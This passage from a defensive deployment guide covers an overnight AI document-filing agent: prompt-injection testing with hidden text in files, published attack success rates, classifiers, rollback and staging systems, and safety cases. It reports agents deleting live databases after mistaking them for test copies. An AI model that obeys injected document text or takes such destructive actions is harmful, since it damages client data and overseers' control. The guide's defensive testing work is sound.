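For each goal, the tester should put the hostile text in different places: the visible page, white or tiny text, a Word comment, the file's metadata, the file name and a scanned image. It should also appear early in some batches and late in others. Each hostile file needs a harmless version with an innocent sentence hidden in the same way. If the agent mishandles both, the unusual formatting may be the cause. Thienpreecha and Subramanian used similar pairs to check whether detectors were recognising attacks or only oddities in the files.

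The test should use the complete system, with the same model, harness, converter and permissions as the real job. It should run on an isolated computer with dummy clients, because some attacks may work. For each run, the tester records:

- whether the hostile text reached the model
- whether the agent attempted the harmful action
- whether the harm occurred
- whether the agent processed the other documents correctly
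- whether its closing message mentioned the attack

If the PDF reader drops the hidden text, the test doesn't show whether the model would resist the attack, which may work after the next update to the reader. When permissions block the harm, a record of the agent's attempted harmful actions shows how often the permissions were the only protection left. An agent that refuses to process the whole batch is secure, but it doesn't do its job.

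### Attack success rates

The usual measure is:

Attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempts

An attacker can try again and needs only one success. If each attempt has probability p of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. An attacker who sends one invoice a night would make 100 attempts in just over three months.

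Attack attempts are rarely independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. An average rate can therefore overstate the risk for one job and understate it for another, so the office has good reason to test its own jobs.

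Testing with a fixed set of attacks usually understates the risk, because real attackers can revise attacks that fail. Anthropic reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.8, 0.5% of single attempts from a fixed set succeeded. When attackers could refine their methods, the rate was 7% in coding tasks and 31.5% in browser tasks. The tasks also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

Old attacks can be especially misleading. Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that had worked on one model also worked on others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the rest, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers also published 95 attacks, but chose ones that had failed against every closed model they tried. An office that ran them on Claude or GPT would probably see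 no successes and learn very little.

The office's tester should therefore adapt as well, reading the log after each failed attempt, rewriting the hostile text and trying again. The tester should set the number of attempts in advance, perhaps 50 for each goal. Even if every attempt fails, the statistical limit on the error rate applies only to attacks like those the tester wrote. A supplier can go further by using an automated attacker that learns from its failures, such as Gray Swan's Shade.

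### Rates published in 2026

The figures below come from the competition paper (March), Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (July), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Anthropic's figures for Claude are all for models with extended thinking.

| Test | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | People attacked 13 models from late 2025 | 0.5% (Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) per attempt |
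| 1,130 fixed attacks, reported by Anthropic | Claude had no added safeguards | Opus 5: 2.0% within 15 attempts; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| 1,810 fixed attacks, reported by OpenAI | Astra had safeguards on | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% within 15 attempts; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
| Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, run by Anthropic | No added safeguards | Opus 5: 0.56% per attempt; Opus 4.8: 7.03% |
| Adaptive attacks on browser tasks in Claude Cowork, run by Anthropic | Without safeguards, then with Anthropic's strongest set | Opus 5: 3.70%, then 0%; Mythos 5: 29.7%, then 0% |

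The companies used different sets of attacks from the same Gray Swan competitions, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both comparisons and scored seven points worse in OpenAI's.

In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Although the conditions made success harder in one respect, they also helped the attackers, who could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger writing to the accounting office would have to guess the folder names and the agent's tools, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for a single exchange.

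But most attacks counted as successful only if the agent also hid them from the user. Counting the harmful action alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1–3%. These higher figures are the ones to use for an overnight job, since a tax return sent out of the office can't be recalled even if the agent reports it in the morning.

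The competition wasn't fully independent of the developers either. Several AI companies sponsored it, and their employees co-wrote the paper with government researchers from the UK and the US.

The Cowork test is the closest to a background file agent, because people use Cowork to organise files. With the strongest safeguards, called auto mode, no attack worked in any of the 129 scenarios, but with a sample of that size, as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The hostile text was in web pages rather than local documents, so an office can't assume that the same protection works for a PDF. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer public contest that pays people to attack complete agent products, which should give buyers more relevant evidence than tests of models alone.

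### Training, classifiers and restricted designs

Developers can train a model to resist injection. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, then continued the approach with Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. The developer bears most of the training cost, and the office benefits without changing anything.

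But resistance learned in one setting may not carry over to another. Without added safeguards, Mythos 5 gave in to 0.45% of attacks in Anthropic's coding tests but 29.7% in the browser tests. The office also can't inspect the model's training, so it has to repeat its attack tests whenever the model changes. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

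A classifier is a separate program that looks for hostile instructions before the model acts on them. Anthropic's classifier reduced the success rate of attempted coding attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. Auto mode adds a second classifier that examines the agent's outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both.

Most classifiers examine the extracted text, but extraction can discard the evidence that the text was invisible. Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that PromptGuard, a text classifier, missed many hidden attacks in PDFs. Their own detector also examined the file's structure and correctly classified 95.9% of a test set split evenly between hostile files and matching harmless ones. All the files were synthetic, and the researchers don't claim that the detector would do as well on real documents. Another of their models scored perfectly using text alone, but further checks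 showed that it relied on shortcuts in the test data.

Classifiers raise false alarms. If one wrongly flagged 4% of the office's documents, someone would have to check eight harmless ones every morning. Hostile files are rare, so nearly every alarm would be false, and the staff might stop looking closely. A simple rule against invisible text would be worse, because it would also flag ordinary scans with an invisible OCR layer. A classifier can also stop legitimate actions, and buyers should ask how often auto mode does so.

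The strongest protection is a design in which text from a document can't choose the agent's actions. Dziemian and colleagues call for such designs because some attacks needed only small changes to work on many models. One template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

For the nightly job, the office could split the work between a model and an ordinary program:

1. The program opens a new session for each document and gives the model no tools.
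2. The model returns only a client number from the office's list and, for an invoice, its number, date and total.
3. The program rejects anything that doesn't fit the expected form, then files the document and adds the row itself.

A hostile invoice could still make the model return the wrong client or total for that invoice. It couldn't affect the other 199 documents, delete anything or contact anyone, because the model has no way to do so. The program should store invoice numbers as plain text, since a spreadsheet may treat an entry beginning with an equals sign as a formula.

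This design costs more to build and to run, because the model has to read the same instructions in each of the 200 sessions. It also loses much of an agent's flexibility. The model can't open an earlier letter to work out which client a document belongs to, so more documents would go to "Needs review". The design is probably worth these drawbacks for a job that does the same work every night. It would suit a general assistant much less well, because nobody can list the assistant's actions in advance.

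Microsoft has tried to keep more of that flexibility. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the company developed FIDES, a system that uses information flow control. Such systems label data by its source and track what it influences, so that fixed rules can block a sensitive action if an untrusted document led to it. Strict rules can also block useful work, such as replying to a client's email, where the agent has to let the email influence the reply.

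### Files that attack the reader or converter

Some malicious files exploit a bug in the program that opens them, such as a PDF reader or a Word converter, and contain no instructions for the model. They may be able to run the attacker's code with that program's permissions. Even a model that resists every prompt injection can't prevent this, because the damage can happen before the model receives any text. The nightly job also opens every file it receives, including attachments that a cautious employee would delete.

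The office should keep these programs up to date, turn off macros (small programs stored inside Office documents) and run a virus scan before the agent starts. The converter needs its own sandbox with no network access, where it can only read one document and write one PDF. It shouldn't share an account with the move tool, which can write to every client's folder.

Other files can stop the job without taking control of the agent. A small compressed file may expand until it fills the disk, and a malformed file may make the converter hang. PromptArmor found that after Claude tried to read a text file with a name ending in ".pdf", every later message in that conversation produced an error. In the nightly job, one such file near the start of a long session could leave most of the documents unprocessed. The harness should check that each file's contents match its type, limit time, memory and disk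 space, and start a new session after a failure.

A tester can check these protections without handling real malware. The EICAR test file is a harmless file that antivirus companies have agreed their products should detect. The tester can add a PDF cut off halfway, a password-protected document, a text file renamed as a PDF and a file just over the size limit. The run passes if each file goes to "Needs review" and the agent still processes the other documents.

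## Undoing the agent's changes

Some damage will get past both the tests and the permissions. Davidov recovered his wife's photos only because iCloud keeps removed files for 30 days. Of the cases with a known outcome that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% were unrecoverable. The office has to set up recovery before the first run, because most methods can't restore anything from before they were turned on.

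### What each recovery method covers

| Method | What it can restore | What it misses | Does it survive an agent that can delete the history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle Bin or Trash | Files deleted through the desktop | Overwritten files and most files deleted by a shell command | No, the agent can empty it |
| Cloud version history | Earlier versions and deleted files, for a limited time | Files outside the synchronised folders | Usually, unless the agent can use the online account |
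| Backup | Files as they were at the last backup | Later work | Only if the agent can't write to the backup |
| Git | Every version that someone saved in it | Files outside the project and files the user excluded | Only if there is another copy elsewhere |
| Filesystem snapshot | A folder or disk as it was at one moment | Work created and lost between snapshots | Yes, if only an administrator can delete snapshots and the agent isn't one |
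| Overlay filesystem | Everything from before the run | The separate steps within the run | Yes, if the agent can't reach the originals |
| Undo button | Actions that the product recorded | Often shell commands and older actions | Depends on where the product keeps its record |

When an agent overwrites a file, nothing goes to the Recycle Bin, because the file still exists. Cloud version history usually keeps the old contents if the service uploaded them before the agent changed the file. An agent that deletes files on the computer normally doesn't affect the online history. But an agent that controls a browser could also empty the online bin if the user is logged in to the service.

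Whether a backup survives an agent's mistake depends on where the office keeps it. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* describes how a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The agent had guessed that its command would affect only a test copy. The hosting company kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, so the command deleted them as well. More than 30 hours later, the hosting company still couldn't tell PocketOS's founder whether the data could be recovered, though he later confirmed that it had been.

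Backups can also be incomplete. In July, Claude Opus 5 wiped a database after mistaking the live system for the test one, and the backups saved only part of the data, according to SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026).

Git has the same weakness as the PocketOS backups, because it stores its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete or overwrite. Craig lost most of his Git data this way. Zhong and colleagues add that users often exclude sensitive and large files from Git, so the history may lack the documents that matter most.

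A filesystem is the part of an operating system that organises files on a disk. Some filesystems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take snapshots, but they use their own disk formats, so the office would have to move its archive to a new disk. Restoring a whole disk from a snapshot also discards any work the staff have done since it was taken.

An overlay filesystem puts a layer on top of the original files and writes the agent's changes only to that layer, so deleting the layer undoes the whole run. OverlayFS, the version built into Linux, copies a file's full contents into the layer when the agent renames it, which makes it poorly suited to a job that mostly moves files.

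The office should keep at least one copy of its history where the agent's account can't change it. For example, a second computer could use its own password to fetch the files every evening. The computer that runs the agent would then store no password for the backup, so a mistaken command or a hijacked agent couldn't use one.

### Undo buttons

TecnoAndroid reported that Copilot had an undo button in Microsoft's November demonstration, but Clubic's *Windows 11 : Copilot va bientôt pouvoir faire le ménage* said nobody yet knew whether users would be able to cancel a botched operation. A move is the easiest change to reverse, especially while the list of moves is still on the screen. The demonstration didn't show what the button does for a file the agent has replaced, or whether it still works the next morning.

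Developers can build an undo function by storing the opposite of each action. *enclawed* (2026) describes a security framework of the same name for AI assistants that works this way. The organisation that runs the assistant registers an opposite for each action as it happens, such as moving a file back to its old folder. To undo the last five actions, the program runs their opposites, starting with the most recent. If one fails, the program reports the error and continues with the rest, so a rollback can finish with some files still in the wrong place. The record also has limited room, by default half of the computer's memory, and the program treats any action that drops out of it as final.

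An overwrite can't be undone unless the old contents were saved. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that saves a file's contents before each change. These saved copies cover only changes made through the agent's own file tools, so OpenDev also keeps a separate, hidden Git history and updates it at every step that modifies files.

Claude Code's built-in undo function doesn't track changes made by shell commands either, according to Anthropic. It also skips symbolic links, and by default it deletes a session's saved file versions about 30 days after the most recent one. Anthropic's *file checkpointing* describes the same shell-command limitation in the toolkit developers use to build their own agents.

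Claude Code creates a restore point each time the user sends a prompt, so an overnight job started from a single prompt would have only one, at the beginning. If the agent edited document 150 wrongly, returning to that point would also undo its correct edits to the other documents.

### How YoloFS stages changes

YoloFS, the experimental Linux filesystem that asks for permission by file path, also stages the agent's changes. It sits between the agent and the real files:

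1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS puts the contents of new and changed files in a separate store and leaves the originals alone.
2. YoloFS keeps a map of where each file's contents are, so the agent sees the folders as if its changes were real. A move or deletion changes only the map.
3. YoloFS adds each change to a journal, along with what the map showed before the change.
4. After each command, YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed, moved or deleted.
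5. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can go forward again if going back was the mistake.
6. The user reviews the result and then commits it, discards it or leaves it for later. YoloFS rejects any attempt by the agent to commit.

The journal and the store are both on the disk, so staged changes survive if the computer crashes at three in the morning.

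Suppose the agent moves a letter from the inbox to Adams's folder, overwrites Brown's report and deletes Brown's contract, using one command for each.

| Command | What the agent sees | What the journal records | What is really on the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move letter.docx from Inbox to Adams | The letter in Adams | A move from Inbox to Adams | The letter in Inbox |
| Overwrite Brown/report.pdf | The new report | A change from the original to stored file 1 | The old report |
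| Delete Brown/contract.pdf | No contract | A deletion of the original | The contract |

After the third command, the agent sees that the contract is gone and returns to the snapshot taken after the second. The contract reappears in its view, while the move and the overwrite remain. In the morning, the office manager finds one moved file and one changed file to review. She can commit the changes, in which case YoloFS moves the real letter and replaces the real report, or discard them and leave both files as they were.

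She may want to keep the move and reject the overwrite. Because the move came first, she could do this by returning to the snapshot taken after the first command. If the overwrite had come first, every snapshot containing the move would also contain the overwrite. Zhong and colleagues describe committing or discarding a session as a whole, so the office would do better to give each batch of ten documents its own session, as it should anyway to avoid losing instructions.

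### How well agents corrected their own damage

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. One command was supposed to format code but also deleted documentation. The destructive effect was hidden either in a short script that the agent could read or in a program whose source code wasn't available.

Without YoloFS, the agents did badly:

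- **Claude Code** let the damage happen in ten tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program, worked out what it would do and asked the user.
- **GitHub Copilot** also failed ten tasks and asked the user about one.
- **Gemini CLI** failed nine and couldn't run the command in the other two.
- **Codex** asked in all 11 whether to run the command outside its sandbox, which the researchers didn't count as a success.

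The researchers then ran Claude Code with YoloFS. They didn't advise the agent to look for damage, but after each command it received a list of the files that had changed. It noticed the damage and returned to an earlier snapshot in 8 of the 11 tasks (73%), though with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 94%. In one of those 8, a program that should only have checked code for errors deleted two files, and the agent reasoned that this was unusual and went back.

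In the other three tasks, Claude Code accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. One script copied source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. A filing agent could easily make the same mistake when a document is deleted after being copied.

YoloFS kept the real files safe in all 11 tasks, because no change reached them without a commit. In three of the tasks, a user would still have had to spot the problem during the review. If a program had committed everything automatically, the damage would have reached the real files.

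The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. One wrong deletion would be much harder to notice among hundreds of legitimate changes after an agent had worked overnight on 200 documents.

With staging, Claude Code succeeded on the 112 routine tasks about as often as usual (99%) and needed fewer responses from the user. A large programming job ran about as fast on YoloFS as on an ordinary Linux filesystem, apart from 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS couldn't create more than about 50 snapshots, too few for a job with hundreds of commands.

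The researchers tested their own system, which runs only on Linux. An accounting office that uses Windows can't install it, but can copy the main idea by having the agent write its output and a list of proposed moves to its work folder, and having a separate program decide which of them to apply to the real files.

### Who commits at night

YoloFS relies on a user to commit changes, and no user is there at two in the morning. The simplest and, in theory, safest rule is to hold every change until someone arrives. But checking 200 placements at ten seconds each takes 33 minutes, and after a few weeks without a serious mistake, the reviewer will probably start accepting the whole list unread. The documents also stay out of the client folders until the review is finished, which is a nuisance for colleagues who need them at eight.

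The office could instead let a program commit moves automatically and hold only deletions and overwrites for a person to review. A move preserves the file's contents, and the log records its original location, so the move is easy to reverse. Deletions and overwrites remove contents, and the nightly job should almost never need them. On a normal morning the list of held changes would be empty or very short, so the reviewer would have a reason to read it.

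Some moves still need to wait, because moving a document can also disclose it. The nightly job could use these rules:

| Proposed change | What the program does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a folder that only staff can open | Commits it | The program can move the file back |
| Move to a folder that a client can open | Holds it | The client could read someone else's document before morning |
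| New PDF | Commits it | The Word original is still there |
| New invoice rows | Adds them, marked "unchecked" | Nobody should pay an invoice from an unchecked row |
| Deletion or overwrite | Holds it | It removes contents |

The program has to evaluate changes together, because one may depend on another. Suppose the agent proposes to delete last year's report.pdf and then move this year's report.pdf into its place. If the program holds the deletion but commits the move, the new file either conflicts with the old one or overwrites it. The program should therefore hold any move that depends on a held change.

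It should also hold the whole night's work if the totals look wrong. If 200 documents arrived and the agent proposes 900 moves, the agent has probably started to reorganise the archive. Each move could be undone, but the staff would arrive unable to find their documents.

Like the move tool, this program needs its own account, so that the agent can't edit its rules or commit an overwrite itself.

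### When staff have edited a file in the meantime

The longer the office holds a change, the more likely somebody is to edit the real file first. Suppose the agent proposes a corrected version of a letter at two o'clock, and Maria edits the same letter at a quarter past eight. If the office manager commits the agent's version at nine, it overwrites Maria's edit. The agent has caused a destructive error even though its work was fine and a person approved it.

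The commit program can prevent this by recording each file's content hash when the agent first reads it and checking the hash again before it commits anything:

- **The hash is the same:** the program goes ahead.
- **The agent proposed a new version, but the file has changed:** the program saves the agent's version beside the real one under another name, and a person chooses.
- **The agent proposed a move, and the file has changed:** the program moves the current version, unless someone has the file open.
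- **Someone has already moved or deleted the file:** the program drops the agent's proposal and reports it.

The same problem arises when the office reverses changes it has already committed. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this in 300 tasks. In each, an agent changed its own harness, a second, legitimate change followed, and only the first had to be undone. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 times because it also erased the second change. Restoring only the parts that the unwanted change affected worked best, as long as their exact earlier state was known. These were changes to software, but an office that restores Monday's snapshot on Wednesday would lose two days of work for the same reason.

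A rollback in the middle of a run must also account for the model's context. Suppose the agent has filed 120 documents when someone restores the folders to their state after document 50. The model's context still shows 120 filed documents, so the agent continues with document 121 and leaves documents 51 to 120 in the inbox.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solved this by restoring the context and the files together. The agent decides when to go back and keeps a summary of the failed attempt so that it can try something else. On 82 engineering assignments, this worked better than continuing from the damaged state, starting over, or having a second model reject unsafe actions in advance. Ending the session and starting a new one is simpler for the nightly job, because each document is a separate task and the agent has little progress to lose.

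### What a rollback cannot reverse

A rollback restores files. It doesn't reach anything that has already left them:

- **Data that someone has read.** If a client has opened another client's tax return, moving the document back doesn't make him forget it. If a password has leaked, the office has to change it.
- **Messages and uploads.** Zhuang and colleagues state that their system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. Unless the model runs on the office's own computer, this includes the documents that the agent sends to the model provider every night.
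- **Decisions that people have based on the files.** If the office has submitted a tax return with a wrong total, for example, it has to file a correction.

Researchers have done little work on these cases. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a way to reverse outside effects, such as a payment.

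The office therefore has to stop irreversible actions before they happen. An overnight agent can leave its messages as drafts for someone to approve. Similarly, the agent in Microsoft's October demonstration waited for approval before sending its email, according to Infobae.

Delaying an irreversible action can also leave time to cancel it. If the office waits at least two working days before paying invoices the agent has entered, an error found on the first day can be corrected before any money is sent. The office should base the delay on how long it usually takes to find errors, since a two-day wait doesn't help with an error that isn't found until the end of the month.

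### A recovery drill

An office can have backups, version history and a log of every move and still fail to recover, perhaps because the one person who knows the password is on holiday. A drill shows whether recovery works. The office should do it on a copy of its archive, with a separate copy of the backups:

1. A script takes a manifest of the archive.
2. The script damages 300 files in known ways. It deletes a client folder, overwrites some documents, empties others and moves the rest to the wrong places. Working from the agent's account, it also tries to delete the backups and logs.
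3. Two employees do an hour of normal work on the damaged copy, and the script records their 40 edits.
4. Someone who didn't prepare the drill learns only that "some files are missing" and has to recover them from the office's written instructions.
5. The script takes a final manifest and compares it with the original one and with the record of the 40 edits.

Step 3 is easy to leave out, but without it a method that erases everyone's morning would look perfect. The office calculates three results:

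- **Files restored** = damaged files that have their original contents and location again ÷ files damaged
- **Time taken** = time from the first report of a problem to the final check
- **Later work lost** = employees' edits that the recovery erased ÷ edits they made

If an employee edited a damaged file, its original contents are no longer the right target, so the script should leave that file out of the first measure and count it only in the third.

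Timing starts when the problem is reported because finding out what the agent damaged may take longer than restoring it. The invented results below compare two methods.

| Method | Files restored | Time taken | Later work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole snapshot | 300 of 300 | 10 minutes | 40 of 40 edits |
| Reverse the agent's changes one file at a time | 294 of 300 | 45 minutes | 0 of 40 edits |

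Restoring the whole snapshot is quicker and brings back every file, but it loses all the work the employees did afterwards. The office could combine the methods by reversing the agent's changes file by file, opening the snapshot in a separate folder and copying the six missing files from there.

The office should repeat the drill with damage that nobody notices until long after a 30-day limit on recovering deleted files. The tester can choose a file that changed 14 months ago and ask for the version from before the change. If no copy remains, the office needs a backup that it keeps for longer. The extra storage is likely to cost less than reconstructing a client's accounts.

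## Deciding when the agent may run unattended

The tests and the recovery drill give the office results such as a placement accuracy, an error rate for invoices and a list of failed attacks. The office can't tell from these whether the agent may run unattended until somebody decides which results are acceptable. It should record that decision in a short document, which safety engineers call a safety case, with four parts: a claim about what the agent can do, the evidence for it, the conditions under which it holds, and a threshold for each severity of error.

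The claim that justifies running the agent unattended has to be specific enough for a test to refute, such as "the agent misfiles fewer than 1% of new documents with this model and these permissions", rather than "the agent is reliable", which is too vague to test.

### Choosing the thresholds

The office can set a threshold for each kind of error by working backwards from the harm it could bear:

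Threshold = errors the office could bear in a period ÷ chances to make them in that period

Two misfiled documents a night would take up about 20 minutes of staff time, so the office might set the threshold for misfiling at 2 ÷ 200, or 1%. It might accept permanently losing a document once in 14 years, or about 5,000 nights, which gives a threshold of one run in 5,000.

The office has to set these figures before testing. Someone who has already seen a misfiling rate of 1.3% will find it easy to justify a limit of 1.5%.

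The agent passes only if the upper confidence limit on its misfiling rate is below the threshold. Suppose it misfiles four of 1,000 documents in five nights of dry runs. The observed rate is 0.4%, but errors cluster, and if clustering halves the number of independent tests, the upper limit is 1.3%. With eight misfilings among 2,000 documents in ten nights and the same clustering, the limit falls to 0.9% and the agent passes. An office that expects a rate near 0.4% should therefore plan ten nights from the start.

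If the agent fails, the office can improve its instructions, add a safeguard or narrow the claim, for example by leaving Harlow Holdings' documents to the staff. The office then needs to test the agent again on new documents.

### A one-page case for the nightly job

An asterisk marks an assumed figure, which the office would replace with its own.

| Error | Threshold | Test result | Highest rate that fits the result |
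|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed content | 1 in 5,000 runs* | No attempted overwrite in 150 runs on copies*; the move tool refused all 300 scripted attempts* | Just under 1 in 5,000 |
| Successful attack | No harm in any attempt | No harm in 50 attempts at each of five goals* | 6% of similar attempts at each goal |
| Wrong invoice that no person reviewed | 2% of those invoices* | 3 wrong among 450* | 1.7% |
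| Misfiled document | 1% of documents* | 8 among 2,000* | 0.9% |

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| The agent may | File new documents in folders that only staff can open, create PDFs and draft invoice rows |
| A person decides in the morning | Every deletion, every overwrite and every move to a folder that a client can open |
| A person reads | Doubtful invoices (about 15 of 60 a night*) and everything under "Needs review" |
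| Conditions | The tested model, harness and permissions; a new session for every ten documents; at most 300 documents a night*; a backup from that evening that the agent can't reach |
| The job stops if | The agent requests more than three deletions*, proposes more moves than there are new documents, or runs on a different model |
| Responsible person | The office manager, who renews or withdraws the case after six months* |

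The evidence on attacks is the weakest part of the case because it does not rule out a 6% success rate. The case is acceptable only because a hijacked agent could do little. Its tools have no network access, and a person sees every move to a client's folder.

Staff also have to check the invoice data. Three errors in 450 invoices is about one every three nights, so each new row stays marked "unchecked" until someone compares it with the invoice.

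A written case also replaces most approval prompts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave its own warning about approval fatigue in August 2026. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST described an alternative called "flight plans", in which people approve a range of actions in advance. The office's written case also sets out a pre-approved range, and the harness stops the agent when it leaves that range.

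### Staged release

Microsoft took what it called a phased approach to releasing Copilot Actions. In a November 2025 preview, it offered volunteers "a narrow set of use cases" while it improved the model's performance and collected feedback. It promised more detailed security and privacy controls before general release. The preview exposed problems unrelated to the model's judgement. For instance, computers wouldn't sleep during an active Copilot conversation, and some company machines kept leftover profiles from agent accounts.

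But Microsoft didn't announce an error rate or any other result that would end the narrow phase. Without one, a company can widen a release because the schedule calls for it. The office should write down what has to happen before each step:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposals only | List the changes it would make | Ten nights* that meet the filing and invoice thresholds, with no proposed deletions | A missed threshold: the ten nights start again |
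| 2. Supervised runs | Change real files for five clients* while an employee watches | Ten runs* with clean manifests, including one with a locked file and one with a path that is too long | A missing hash or an attempt to leave the permitted folders: back to stage 1 |
| 3. Unattended runs | Work on full copies, then move real documents into staff folders | 150 runs on copies* before the first real move, then 60 nights* without an unexplained stop | An unexplained stop: back to stage 2. Lost content: back to stage 1 |
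| 4. Wider powers | Use one new power at a time, such as filing in folders that clients can open | A separate written case for each power | A failure involving the new power: the agent loses it |

Supervised runs happen in the daytime, so they can miss problems that occur only at night, such as a Windows update that restarts the computer. Some of the test runs on copies of the files should therefore take place at two in the morning.

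A long period without incidents is a poor reason to give an agent wider powers. Sixty clean nights show only that destructive errors happen on fewer than about 5% of nights, and they provide no evidence about powers the agent hasn't used.

Someone also has to decide when a stopped agent may start again. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that these include severity scores, drills and ways to stop an agent quickly, and that an organisation should start or resume work only when its leadership is satisfied with the risks. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the organisation should first confirm that it has contained the problem. The agencies wrote mainly for companies that train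 and evaluate advanced agents, but the rule suits a small office too. Otherwise, the person who most wants the documents filed on time may restart the agent without considering the risks.

### Logs and automatic stops

The agent's behaviour may change after the office tests it, so the office also needs a way to notice changes. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) recommends planning on the assumption that "incidents are inevitable" and strengthening the controls that detect them. It warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may have to suspend far more than necessary. With good logs, the office could suspend filing for one client instead of the whole job.

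The harness should write its log where the agent's account can't change it. Microsoft's principles for Windows agents call for a tamper-evident log, in which any later change is detectable. A program can make a log tamper-evident by storing a hash of the previous entry with each new one, so that an altered entry no longer matches its hash. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST included a similar requirement in ten tenets for agent identity, published on 27 October. NIST conceded that current standards and technology don't meet every tenet.

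Logs from other systems are also useful. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends relying on records made by the system the agent acts on. For the nightly job, that could be the online storage service's record of who moved each file.

The manifest check should run after every job and send a report even when it finds nothing wrong. If it reports only failures, the office can't tell a clean night from one when the checking script crashed. A missing report should therefore count as a failed run.

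A morning check is too late for some failures. The script that deleted Craig's live files in September removed about 540 a second. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The stop has to be automatic and act before the deletion, and it should count files rather than commands.

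The limit of three deletions suits the nightly job, but a job that regularly removes temporary files needs a higher one. If the busiest of 30 normal nights had 12 deletions, the office might set the limit at 20 and still hold any deletion outside the temporary folder.

The agencies' October practices also define a near miss as an event that could easily have become an incident. A blocked deletion is one example. The office should review it even though no file was lost, whether the model made a mistake or followed malicious instructions in an invoice. The agencies exclude prompt injection from their definition of a "control incident", but the office needs to know about both causes.

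### Random review

A person still has to look for misfiled documents. Suppose the agent misfiles one of the 200 documents each night, a rate that the one-page case allows. Each morning, a script picks 20 documents at random and an employee checks their folders. The sample includes the misfiled document on 20 ÷ 200, or 10%, of nights. The chance of finding at least one in 30 nights is:

1 − 0.9^30 = 0.96, or 96%

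This assumes that the employee recognises every wrong folder. If they recognise only 80%, the probability falls to 92%. The office can test the employee by occasionally adding a dummy letter that it has misfiled on purpose.

Over the 30 nights, the review catches an average of three misfiled documents and misses the other 27. Its main use is to reveal patterns, so an employee who finds one misfiled letter should search for others like it. The review detects errors much sooner when many occur on the same night. If the agent misfiles 20 documents in one night, the next morning's sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

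The office also needs to decide how many errors should stop the job, since it expects some. It could stop the job if the review finds seven or more errors in the 600 documents checked over 30 nights. An agent that misfiles one document a night would reach that limit by chance about 3% of the time. If its rate rose to four a night, it would reach the limit about 95% of the time.

### When to test again

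Changing the model invalidates most of the evidence in the case, because a different system now chooses the folders and reads the totals. The agent should go back to stage 1 and repeat the filing, invoice and attack tests, along with the 150 runs on copies. The 300 scripted attempts to overwrite a file remain valid, because no model took part in them. Safeguards outside the model therefore reduce the retesting needed, as well as making the job safer.

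After a harness update, the office should repeat those scripted attempts, the permission tests and some full-sized runs on copies. An update can change what the agent remembers or which tools it has, even if the model stays the same. After an update to Windows or the converter, the office should repeat the permission and conversion tests. It should also test again when it changes the agent's instructions, takes on clients with unfamiliar documents or expects more than 300 documents a night.

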